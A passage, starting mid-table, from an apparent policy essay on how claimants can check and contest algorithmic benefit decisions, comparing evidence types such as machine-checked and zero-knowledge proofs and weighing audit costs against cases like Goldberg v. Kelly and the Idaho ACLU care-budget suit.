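| Linked documents | The evidence cited | Show that a document is wrong or does not support the claim | That the agency left nothing out |
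| Argument or Bayesian network | The premises and how they combine | Deny a premise or add a new one | The structure and any untested numbers |
| Machine-checked proof | The premises and the formal rule | Deny a premise, or show that the formal rule misstates the law | The proof checker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Which committed model produced the flag, and from what input | Show that the proof fails or covers the wrong model or input | That the model is accurate and the input is true |
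| Agreement among systems | Several results | Show that the systems share a source of error | That their other errors are independent |

The claimant could do some of these checks, such as opening the payroll file or adding up a score, in an afternoon at no cost. Others can require expensive hardware. Anyone may recheck a Lean proof, but Xena's post describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the checker depended on the producer for hardware.

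Checking whether the model suits the facts costs the most because it usually takes an expert. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026) cites the University of Waterloo's view that expert review can be costly and delay trials. 3M's expert in the Watson Grinding case charged $90,000 for one report. A company facing millions in damages can pay that, but nobody would pay it to recover $2,000 in benefits.

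Claimants usually cannot count on public money either. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments and must let them bring a lawyer, but need not provide one. In England, Parliament removed most benefits cases from legal aid in 2013. The number of people receiving it for such cases fell from about 83,000 in 2012–13 to 440 in 2016–17.

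Sharing the cost of an audit works better than leaving each person to pay for one. Idaho once used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of about 4,000 people and obtained the formula. Its experts found serious faults in the data, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method violated due process. None of the 4,000 could sensibly have paid for that work alone. If a $90,000 audit covered 3,000 flagged benefit claims, it would cost $30 a claim. The agency should pay, since it saves money by using the model and can commission the audit before flagging anyone.
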